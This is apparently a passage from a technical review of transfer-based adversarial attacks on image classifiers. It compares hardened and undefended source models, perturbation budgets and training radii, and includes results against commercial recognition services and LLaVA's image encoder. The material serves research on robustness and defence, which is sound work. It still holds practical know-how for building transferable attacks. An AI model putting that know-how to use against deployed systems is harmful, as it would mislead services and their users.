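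The PGD-trained network passes the test, since direct attacks hurt it most. Athalye and colleagues also attacked networks trained this way and could not lower their robustness below the level that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

Here, attacks transferred down more than up. Attacks from the PGD-trained network lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 15.5 points, while attacks from the undefended network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.3 points. In a narrower version of the network, the drops were 20.9 and 1.3 points. These figures count every attack, including the many that failed on the PGD-trained network they came from.

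Even so, attacks found on the PGD-trained network transferred poorly to the undefended one, leaving it with 79.7% accuracy. Attacks from an undefended copy reduced its accuracy to 0%. Against the PGD-trained target, attacks from the PGD-trained source were far more effective, so the best source in this experiment was the one trained the same way as the target.

### Whether stronger attacks transfer less

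Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step attacks, and concluded that single-step attacks were best for targets the attacker can't inspect. Their hardened network therefore seemed safe from transferred attacks, because it resisted single-step attacks and the multi-step attacks that could beat it would rarely transfer from another model. Tramèr and colleagues then showed that single-step attacks did work on it when transferred from another model. But they too found that multi-step attacks transferred less well between their ImageNet networks.

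The usual explanation is overfitting. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how a basic iterated attack greedily follows the source model's gradient at each step and can exploit quirks that other models don't share. One team in the competition added momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier steps into each new one, and attacked several source models at once. An image that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The team's approach eased the trade-off between an attack's strength and how well it transferred.

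*Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) likewise reports that multi-step attacks transfer rather easily when the attacker builds them on several models together. But Tramèr and colleagues got no stronger transfer from attacking three networks at once than from attacking them one at a time.

Even plain iterated attacks can transfer well when the source and target models are similar. Between two undefended copies of the network in the table above, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 21.3%, and seven-step PGD reduced it to 0%. From an undefended copy to the PGD-trained network, the number of steps made almost no difference, with accuracy at 85.6% after one step and 86.0% after seven. The early result therefore held for particular attacks and pairs of models, and it gives no general reason to expect that an attack strong enough to beat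 a hardened source will fail on other models.

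## Slightly hardened image classifiers as sources

The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues were poor sources for attacks on undefended networks, but they were trained on fairly large perturbations. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, used much smaller ones and found that a slightly hardened source gives more transferable attacks than either an undefended or a strongly hardened one.

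### The best training radius

Springer and colleagues varied the training radius, the largest perturbation allowed in adversarial training, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of zero means ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they hardened networks of one design, ResNet, at radii up to 1. They then built PGD attacks on each network, with perturbations of up to 2, and tried them on six undefended networks.

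An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. These attacks worked slightly better from sources with radii up to 1/8, peaking at about 1/16, and their success rate fell at larger radii. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. These attacks mostly failed from the undefended source but worked much better from the source with a radius of 1/16.

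A perturbation of radius 1/16, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues allowed every value to change by 8, a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. That is nearly 30 times as far, so their networks were probably well past the peak.

The same three researchers repeated the test on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). Their sources were ten ResNet50 networks with training radii from 0 to 5. On each source, they built targeted attacks from 1,000 images with randomly chosen wrong labels, using 300 steps and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Eight of the target models were, like ResNet50, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The others included ViT, a transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, and CLIP, which learned to match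 images with captions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen label.

| Target | Source radius 0 | Source radius 0.1 | Source radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Average of all eight convolutional networks | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded most often at a radius of about 0.1, and their success kept falling at radii of 3 and 5. Attacks on ViT and CLIP worked better at a radius of 1 than at 0.1, and almost never worked when they came from the undefended source.

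These are per-attempt rates with a fixed target in each row, so they measure yield. However, each radius had only one source network, so some of the differences could come from the starting weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, 2023) later trained three networks at each radius and found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

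### Robust and non-robust features

Springer and colleagues explain the peak by the features that networks learn. A feature $f$ turns an image into a number that measures how strongly some pattern is present, and in practice it is one unit in the network's next-to-last layer. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Following earlier work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

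$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within a radius $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make that feature misleading. The outline of a dog might be a robust feature, and the fine texture of its nose a non-robust one.

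Many small details predict "dog" about equally well, and each network may learn a different selection of them. An attack on an undefended source can succeed by changing a few details that this network relies on but another may ignore. A slightly hardened source no longer relies on the most fragile details, so an attack has to change larger patterns. Other networks are more likely to use those patterns, or smaller details within them. But a strongly hardened source ignores many small patterns, so attacks built on it leave them unchanged, and an undefended target can still use them to find the right label.

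To test whether networks share features, Springer and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted it until its features in one network matched those of the original. The new image contained only the information that this network used to recognise the original. A separate undefended network correctly labelled 58.3% of the images rebuilt using an undefended network, 83.7% of those rebuilt using a network hardened at a radius of 1/32, and 56.3% of those rebuilt using one hardened at a radius of 1. The undefended network therefore had more in common with a slightly hardened network than with another undefended one.

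In the ImageNet study, Springer and colleagues tested the same idea with attacks. They perturbed one image until the source's features resembled those of an unrelated image, then checked whether the target's features for the two images had also become similar. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. With ViT as the target, the similarity was 0.07 for the undefended source, 0.21 for sources with radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.09 at a radius of 5. With Xception, a convolutional network, it was 0.46 for the undefended source, 0.59 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.40 at 5. The similarity peaked at roughly the same radii as the attacks' success.

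Weaker evidence suggests that the fragile details are parts of larger patterns. Springer and colleagues trained a network on images in which only non-robust features were meant to predict the label. It correctly labelled 21% to 35% of the images rebuilt from hardened networks, compared with 10% by chance. But some robust features might also have predicted the label in its training data. In a stricter version, where robust features pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was only 11% to 17%. The researchers argue that any accuracy above chance is notable in this version, because the robust features should have pushed it below chance.

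### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the same peak by the shape of the loss. Let $F$ be the source and $G$ the target, with losses $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$. The first quantity is the average curvature of the source's loss:

$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The matrix $\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A model is smooth when $\sigma_F$ is small, which means that its gradient changes little as the image changes. The second quantity is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two models:

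$$S(F,G)=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_F\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F\|\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|}$$

When similarity is high, a change that increases the source's error also tends to increase the target's. Smoothness determines how far from the original image the direction of that change stays useful. If the source's gradient turns sharply after a short distance, the attack follows turns that the target's gradient may not share.

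Zhang and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem that combines the two. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;C-k\sqrt{1-S_{\min}}$$

Transfer here means that both models label the original image correctly and the attacked image wrongly. $S_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, and $k$ is positive. $C$ is larger when the source is smoother, when the attack fools the source more often, and when both models make fewer mistakes on unattacked images.

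The theorem guarantees little in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.14 between an undefended ResNet18 and an undefended VGG16 on CIFAR-10. If the attack almost always fools the source, $k$ is about 1.4, and even this average similarity would make the subtracted term about 1.3. The guaranteed probability is then probably below zero, so the evidence for the explanation has to come from measurements.

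Adversarial training makes a network smoother because its loss splits into two parts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is the most that a perturbation can add to it. If $x$ is a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the second part is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$. Training therefore penalizes curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the training radius.

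In the experiments, curvature dropped steeply at small radii and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to undefended targets declined gradually. At first the source becomes much smoother and loses little similarity, so transfer improves. Once the source is smooth, further hardening mostly reduces similarity, and transfer gets worse.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity declines because a hardened network learns from attacked images, which look less like natural ones as the radius grows. They tested this with four common ways of altering training data that involve no attacks, and similarity generally declined with those too. One of them, CutMix, pastes parts of one training image into another and mixes the labels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, CutMix at its strongest setting cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on VGG16 from 71.4% to 15.7%.

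Across all the sources, the attack's success rate on a given target correlated with gradient similarity (0.59 to 0.92) and smoothness (0.41 to 0.77). Together, the two accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates. The attack's success rate on its own source had almost no correlation with transfer, perhaps because the attack nearly always fooled its source.

Other methods can make a source smoother without training it on attacked images. One penalises the network when its outputs are very sensitive to the pixel values. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation, favours weights that still work well after small changes. With VGG16 as the target and a perturbation budget of 8/255, targeted attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time from an undefended source, 52.4% from a lightly hardened one and 77.6% from one trained with both methods. An attacker therefore doesn't need adversarial training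 to get a good source, although smoother networks tend to be somewhat more robust.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) applies the theory to defence. It finds that making a target less smooth protects it from transferred attacks but can let query-based attacks succeed with smaller perturbations.

### What moves the peak

The best radius depends on how the attacker builds the attack. The ImageNet figures above come from attacks that maximised the source's raw score for the chosen label. Springer and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With that loss, the more strongly hardened source became the better one, with average success against the eight convolutional networks of 61.2% at a radius of 1, compared with 53.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 12.8% from the undefended source.

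A second complication is input diversity, which randomly resizes the image before each step so that the attack doesn't overfit to the source. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that, with the transformer Swin-B as the target, input diversity raised the success rate of attacks from an undefended ResNet50 by 13.0 percentage points and lowered that of attacks from a hardened one by 12.5. It also made attacks from the hardened source less successful when the target was another ResNet50, so a difference in design isn't the cause. The attacks in the 2021 ImageNet study included random resizing, which may have weakened those from the more strongly hardened sources and moved the peak to a smaller radius. Resizing can't have created the peak, because the peak also appeared on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD.

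The benefit of light hardening also depends on the perturbation budget. On ImageNette, lightly hardening the source raised the success rate of targeted attacks on VGG16 from 33.6% to 84.7% at a budget of 16/255. At 4/255, the success rate was 2.1% with or without hardening. This fits the smoothness explanation, since a larger perturbation moves the image further from the point where the attacker first computed the gradient.

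*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that untargeted tests with a budget of 16/255 can overestimate transfer. At that budget, plain PGD on a hardened Swin-B source had an average success rate of 78.5% across four targets. The paper's main tests use a smaller budget.

Zhang and colleagues also sent their ImageNette attacks to three commercial image-recognition services. The table shows the success rate of untargeted attacks at 16/255, in percent.

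| Service | Source radius 0 | Source radius 1 | Source radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The slightly hardened source worked best of the three sources against every service. The strongly hardened source matched or beat the undefended one in this test, but at 8/255 it did worse than the undefended one on all three services. An earlier study by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer to commercial services.

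According to *Everywhere Attack* (2025), slightly hardened sources had become an accepted tool for targeted attacks. Its experiments used a training radius of only 0.01. With a hardened ResNet50 as the source, a better attack method still raised the success rate against a Swin transformer from 23.2% to 41.6%.

The peak is little help in choosing among strongly hardened networks, which *RobustBlack* (2024) treats separately from mildly robust ones. Among 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no consistent relationship between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred.

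The best source radius also depends on how robust the target is. When Springer and colleagues tried their ImageNet attacks on networks hardened at a radius of 3, attacks from undefended sources did not transfer, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust. Zhang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a VGG16 hardened at a radius of 0.05. Attacks from an undefended ResNet18 succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for attacks from a ResNet18 hardened at the same radius. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise finds that hardened networks are surprisingly vulnerable to attacks from other hardened networks.

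### Attacks on human observers

People are far more robust to small image perturbations than ordinary classifiers. If hardened sources produce attacks that change widely shared patterns, some of those attacks might work on people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with ResNet50 networks trained at radii of 0, 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to perturb photographs from nine animal categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They then showed the results to 119 people recruited online, for a fifth of a second per image, and asked which of the nine animals each image showed.

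The main results use perturbations that move an image a Euclidean distance of 30. Random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Untargeted attacks from the undefended network barely affected people's answers. With attacks from the network trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal.

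Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make people see a particular animal. Targeted attacks from the network with a radius of 3 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance, while those from the undefended network had no effect. Compared with the radius-3 network, the radius-1 network was much less effective and the radius-10 network was slightly less efficient. The best of the four radii, 3, was well above the 0.1 that worked best against undefended convolutional networks.

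A distance of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 to each pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255, more than the 16 allowed in the classifier experiments. The altered images may also contain visible parts of another animal, so a person who names that animal may not be making a mistake. Still, the networks did more than blend in another picture, because people's answers stayed at the baseline level when the researchers mixed in a photograph of the intended animal with the same limit on the total change.

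## Hardened and undefended image classifiers attacking each other

Slight hardening makes a classifier a better source of attacks, but most published defences harden it much more. Four studies have used these more heavily hardened classifiers as sources, and their conclusions about which source an attacker should use seem to conflict. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* and *RobustBlack* conclude that an attacker should use hardened sources against hardened targets and undefended sources against undefended ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds little transfer in either direction between a hardened network and an undefended one of the same design. *Defense That Attacks* finds that hardened sources are better against both kinds of target.

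The table compares the damage that transferred attacks did in each study. For Fenaux and Awad, the figures are percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. For Djilani and Wang, they are success rates in percent.

| Study and attack budget | Hardened source, undefended target | Undefended source, hardened target | Undefended source, undefended target | Hardened source, hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
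| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 71.4 | 9.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 33.2 | 4.2 |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.9 | 1.5 | 60.1 | 7.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, one pair of networks, 4/255 | 5.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 45.4 | 51.2 |

The first two columns show that downward transfer is larger in every row, as one would expect from the targets' robustness alone. In the yield comparison, hardened sources do better than undefended ones against hardened targets in all three studies that tested this. The results differ only for undefended targets, against which undefended sources do much better in two studies and slightly worse in the study by Awad and colleagues.

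### Matching the source to the target

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models. The hardened models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and the attacks used the same budgets as that ranking. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust hardened models as sources, measuring robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong direct attacks. The table above uses the median model.

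Against undefended targets, attacks from undefended sources lowered accuracy more than attacks from the best of the three hardened sources, by 49.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 points on ImageNet. Against hardened targets, attacks from even the worst of the three hardened sources lowered accuracy more than attacks from undefended sources, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

These are averages over nine attacks, some of them very weak, and a real attacker would choose the best one. Against hardened CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack from an undefended source lowered accuracy by 4.61 points. The best attack from the median hardened source lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. Fenaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks of transfer attacks usually include only undefended sources, so these benchmarks have made hardened models look safer than they are.

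Djilani and colleagues used fewer models but matched them more closely. For most attacks, they used a hardened and an ordinary version of the same network, WideResNet-101-2, as the two sources. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's label. Switching from ordinary to hardened sources lowered the average success rate by 35.19 percentage points on an undefended ResNet-50, but raised it by about 6.4 points on four hardened targets. With only one network of each kind, though, some of the difference could come from other details of how each was trained.

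The relative gain was largest for the strongest targets, such as Swin-L, a large transformer that ranked first among the defences tested. The average success rate of eleven attacks against Swin-L rose from 0.85% to 7.0%. The rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16% for GHOST, which makes many variants of the source model by randomly altering its internal connections, and from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES, which combines several source models and adjusts their weights by querying the target.

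The BASES result is partly a special case because the attack used queries as well as a hardened Swin-B, a smaller model that the same developers had hardened in the same way as Swin-L. The other attacks show that a hardened source helps even when it is less similar to the target. AutoAttack, a strong direct attack with full access to Swin-L's weights, succeeded 26.0% of the time, and several transferred attacks succeeded about a third as often.

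The choice of source can even change which of two targets looks more robust. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines a hardened model with an undefended one, and it did about as well as Swin-L under AutoAttack. A momentum attack from the undefended source succeeded 2.0% of the time on the combination and 0.5% on Swin-L. The same attack from the hardened source succeeded 7.6% of the time on the combination and 8.9% on Swin-L. The researchers suspect that the undefended part of the combination makes it vulnerable to attacks from undefended sources.

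The LGV attack seems to break the matching rule. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, LGV on the most robust CIFAR-10 source lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as the 92.5 points from undefended sources. LGV first trains the source further at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. Djilani and colleagues tested ten such copies of their hardened source under AutoAttack, and all ten misclassified every image. Ten GHOST variants of the same source kept an average accuracy of 51.5%. LGV therefore removes most of the hardening before it builds the attack, so an attacker who has only a hardened model can still turn it into a good source for undefended targets.

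### A game between attacker and defender

If matching pays, the attacker benefits from knowing whether the target is hardened. Fenaux and colleagues estimate how much by treating the choice as a game. The defender deploys a hardened or an undefended model, and the attacker builds attacks on a hardened or an undefended source. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. These are the error rates on ImageNet, in percent, for an attack that averages gradients over nearby images:

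| | Undefended target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended source | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened source | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender always deploys a hardened model, the attacker will use a hardened source. Against that source, however, an undefended model makes slightly fewer errors. If the defender switches to one, the attacker will switch too. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so the best strategy for both is to choose at random with the right probabilities. The defender deploys an undefended model with a probability $q$ that makes both sources equally good for the attacker:

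$$58.16\,q+30.01\,(1-q)=34.84\,q+36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q\approx 0.215$. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended source about 5% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%. If the defender has to commit to one type and reveal it, the best choice is a hardened model, which raises the error rate by 0.34 points to 36.41%.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for nine attacks on two datasets. Revealing the choice left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, but never by more than 1.04 points. In their model, a developer who hardens a classifier therefore loses very little by saying so.

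The way researchers count errors also affects which models look more robust in this game. Under attack from a hardened source, the undefended models have a lower total error rate than the hardened ones, but only because they mislabelled fewer images before the attack (24.22%, compared with 28.34%). The attack added 10.62 points to the undefended models' error rate and 8.07 to the hardened models', so the hardened models resisted it better, even though it came from a hardened source.

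### Transfer between hardened models

The finding that extra robustness doesn't consistently improve a hardened source comes from a small test. Fenaux and colleagues ranked their hardened CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used it to attack all the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the source's robustness and the damage to the targets was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also didn't cover undefended targets.

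Wang and colleagues provide a matrix of success rates, in percent, for PGD at 4/255 on four hardened ImageNet classifiers of different designs. They used 500 images that every model labelled correctly before the attack.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
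| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

The diagonal shows that ConvNeXt-B is the most robust of the four. Attacks built on it fool ResNet-50 in 6.8% of cases, while attacks built on ResNet-50 fool it in 1.4%, so downward transfer is almost five times as large as upward. But attacks from all three other models worked about equally well on ResNet-50, at 6.8%, 7.4% and 7.0%, a gap of three images out of 500 between the best and the worst. Comparing the two directions misleads most in cases like this, where ConvNeXt-B is a much harder target than the others but no better as a source.

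The same study tested seven attacks in both directions between a hardened and an undefended ResNet-50. PGD succeeded on 28 images (5.6%) downward and two (0.4%) upward. Downward transfer was also higher for five of the other six attacks, and the last succeeded 2.2% of the time in each direction. No downward rate exceeded 6.4%. Wang and colleagues use these results to argue that a shared design does little to help attacks transfer when only one of the models is hardened.

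The paper also divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, to allow for differences in the targets' robustness. For PGD on the ResNet-50 pair, the adjusted rate is 5.6% downward (5.6 out of 100) and 1.2% upward (0.4 out of 32.2). The downward rate is then about 4.5 times the upward one, compared with 14 times before the adjustment. Most of the raw difference therefore reflects how hard the hardened network is to fool even directly, although the upward figure is based on only two images.

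Wang finds signs that hardened models share weaknesses, as do Djilani and colleagues. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that hardened targets had more in common with hardened sources than with undefended ones, even when the designs were very different. This fits the one result the studies agree on, that hardened sources are better than undefended ones for attacking hardened targets.

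### Hardened sources that also win against undefended targets

Awad and colleagues hardened 36 ImageNet classifiers of different designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. To test transfer, they used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a hardened and an undefended version. They attacked 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Their attack uses momentum and combines gradients from darkened copies of the image, which helps it transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

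They report the targets' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Accuracy fell to 13.16% for hardened targets attacked from hardened sources, which they describe as a paradox of adversarial training. But hardened targets are less accurate to begin with. Their full results give an average clean accuracy of 64.3% for the hardened targets and 78.3% for the undefended ones, which makes it possible to correct for this:

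| Source | Target | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Hardened | Undefended | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Undefended | Hardened | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Undefended | Undefended | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

Attacks made on hardened models lowered the accuracy of undefended models by as many percentage points as that of other hardened models. But the hardened models lost a larger share of the answers they had gotten right before the attack. Whether hardened models are especially vulnerable to one another therefore depends on which measure is used.

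The correction can't change the ranking of sources, because each comparison keeps the targets fixed. Against undefended targets, hardened sources have an advantage of 6.3 points. That is much smaller than the 25- and 49-point advantages undefended sources had in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, but it is fairly consistent. All four source designs did better on average when hardened, and hardening the source helped in 27 of the 32 individual pairs.

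Three of the five exceptions involve a small model attacking a larger one from the same family: DenseNet121 attacking DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 attacking EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny attacking ViT-Base. In a fourth, EfficientNet-B0 attacks MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of its design from EfficientNet. When the attacker already has a close relative of an undefended target, hardening that relative makes it a worse source. For example, hardening DenseNet121 raised DenseNet201's accuracy under attack from 8.45% to 11.95%.

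This could explain a little of the disagreement with Djilani and colleagues, whose undefended target, ResNet-50, is in the same broad family as their WideResNet source. But it can't explain why Fenaux and colleagues found a large advantage for undefended sources when they used 68 undefended ImageNet targets of many designs.

Training recipes are another possible factor. Awad and colleagues trained the hardened networks themselves but downloaded the undefended ones. They used no extra data augmentation for the hardened convolutional networks, while the downloaded ones used whatever recipes their developers chose. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation makes a network a worse source, so some of the 6.3 points may not come from hardening.

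### Attack budget and training radius

The studies differ most obviously in the size of the attack relative to the changes that the sources had been trained to resist. Awad's sources were trained on changes of up to 2/255, and the attacks were eight times as large, at 16/255. Fenaux, Djilani and their colleagues used attacks about as large as the changes their hardened sources were trained to resist. So perhaps hardened sources are bad at attacking undefended targets when the attacks are close in size to the changes used in training, and good when the attacks are much larger.

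The choice of budget depends partly on when and why a study was done. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that earlier work on transfer commonly used 16/255, and that researchers have since moved to 8/255 and even 4/255 because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at the larger budget. If the explanation is right, this shift would also have changed how useful hardened sources appear.

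The cleanest test changes only the budget and keeps the source and target the same. Wang and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a chat model that answers questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and processed the images with either the ordinary CLIP encoder or one of three hardened versions. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
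| From the hardened encoders to CLIP | 1.8 | 29.7 |
| From CLIP to the hardened encoders | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| From one hardened encoder to another | 8.2 | 30.7 |
| Directly on CLIP | 35.0 | 39.6 |

At 4/255, attacks from the hardened encoders hardly worked on CLIP. At 16/255, they were about three quarters as successful as attacks built on CLIP itself. Upward transfer, from CLIP to the hardened encoders, stayed close to zero. This is strong evidence that the budget matters, but the experiment didn't include a second undefended encoder, so we can't tell whether the hardened encoders became better sources of attacks than an undefended one would have been.

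The results for classifiers point the same way. PGD attacks from the hardened Swin-B succeeded 78.5% of the time at 16/255, while attacks from an undefended ResNet-50 succeeded only 6.2% of the time. However, the two sources have different designs, and an undefended ConvNeXt-B reached 95.5% at the same budget with an attack designed for transfer. The commercial-service tests by Zhang and colleagues are a better comparison because their sources shared a design. In those tests too, the strongly hardened source lost its advantage at the smaller budget.

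A small budget makes a hardened model a worse source of attacks because the model resists most of the attacks built on it. On Wang's four hardened classifiers, direct PGD attacks succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time at 4/255, and between 63% and 95% of the time at 16/255. Attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 succeeded every time even at 4/255. A larger budget therefore gives the attacker many more working attacks on hardened sources but no more on undefended ones. The budget in Awad's transfer experiment was far larger than the sources could resist. Under direct PGD, their accuracy was 26% to 35% at 2/255 and only 4% to 8% at 5/255, which is less than a third of the transfer budget.

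Raising the perturbation budget helps less when an undefended source attacks a hardened target. Djilani and colleagues raised it from 4/255 to 16/255 for attacks from an undefended source on a hardened ResNet-50. The success rate of a momentum attack rose from 1.5% to 10.5%, and all nine attacks that made no queries to the target had success rates of at most 15.6%.

The small training radius in Awad's study probably matters less than the large budget. A change of 2/255 to every value of a standard ImageNet input, which has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, corresponds to a Euclidean distance of

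$$\sqrt{224\times224\times3}\;\times\frac{2}{255}\approx 3.0$$

That is about 30 times the radius that Springer and colleagues found worked best against undefended convolutional networks. The two kinds of training aren't fully equivalent. A Euclidean limit also lets an attack concentrate its changes on a few pixels, so a network trained at a Euclidean radius of 3 has to resist more than Awad's networks did. Awad's networks were still probably trained well beyond the radius that works best, yet they were better sources of attacks than undefended networks.

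Wang and colleagues' warning about tests at 16/255 also applies to these results. A change that large may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier, so a high success rate would be weak evidence of shared weaknesses. Size alone can't explain the results, since equally large changes made using the undefended ResNet-50 fooled other undefended classifiers only 6.2% of the time. But attacks made using hardened classifiers may alter the content of the image. On a standard ImageNet input, 16/255 allows a Euclidean distance of about 24, not far below the 30 at which Gaziv and colleagues used hardened networks to change what people saw. Some of the successful attacks may have produced images that a person would also label differently.

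In one case, a stronger defence also made a better source at a small budget (4/255). Purifiers clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, for example by blurring it or by adding noise and removing it with an image-generating model. Wang and colleagues built attacks through three purifiers in front of the same classifier. Attacks built through a generative purifier succeeded against the unprotected classifier 87.6% of the time, compared with 51.4% and 72.4% for two simple filters. They also succeeded against DiffPure, another generative purifier, 63.6% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the filters.

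The stronger purifier was therefore the better source for both a strong and a weak target. But every system in this test had the same classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker knew most of the target. The result applies to an attacker who can guess which public model a service uses but doesn't know how it filters its inputs. It doesn't contradict the finding that separately trained hardened classifiers are poor sources at this budget.

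The budget explanation fits the evidence better than the alternatives, but nobody has tested it directly. Awad and colleagues tested transfer only at 16/255, and Djilani and colleagues tried larger budgets only with undefended sources. A direct test would use the same hardened and undefended sources to attack the same undefended targets at several budgets, and check whether the ranking of the sources reverses.

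### Attacks that fail on their source

All four studies report transfer as a share of all attempted attacks, and none reports it as a share of the attacks that fooled the source model. When Wang and colleagues divide by the success rate of direct attacks on the target, they correct for the target's robustness but still count attacks that failed on the source.

In early work with other networks, the choice made little difference. Kurakin and colleagues reported both kinds of rate and found the same pattern in each. With a strongly hardened source, the two can be far apart, because so many attacks fail on it. Suppose a share $s$ of attacks beats the source and a share $t$ beats the target. The overlap between the two groups can be no larger than the smaller group, and no smaller than $s+t-1$, so the per-success rate must satisfy

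$$\frac{\max(0,\;s+t-1)}{s}\;\le\;\text{per-success rate}\;\le\;\frac{\min(s,\,t)}{s}$$

For PGD on the ResNet-50 pair of Wang and colleagues, every attack beat the undefended source, so its per-success rate on the hardened target is exactly 0.4%. Attacks beat the hardened source 32.2% of the time, and 5.6% of all attacks made on it beat the undefended target. The published results don't show how many of that 5.6% also beat the source, so its per-success rate could be anything from 0 to 17.4%. It is probably towards the upper end, since an attack that beats a hardened network should have a better than average chance against an undefended one.

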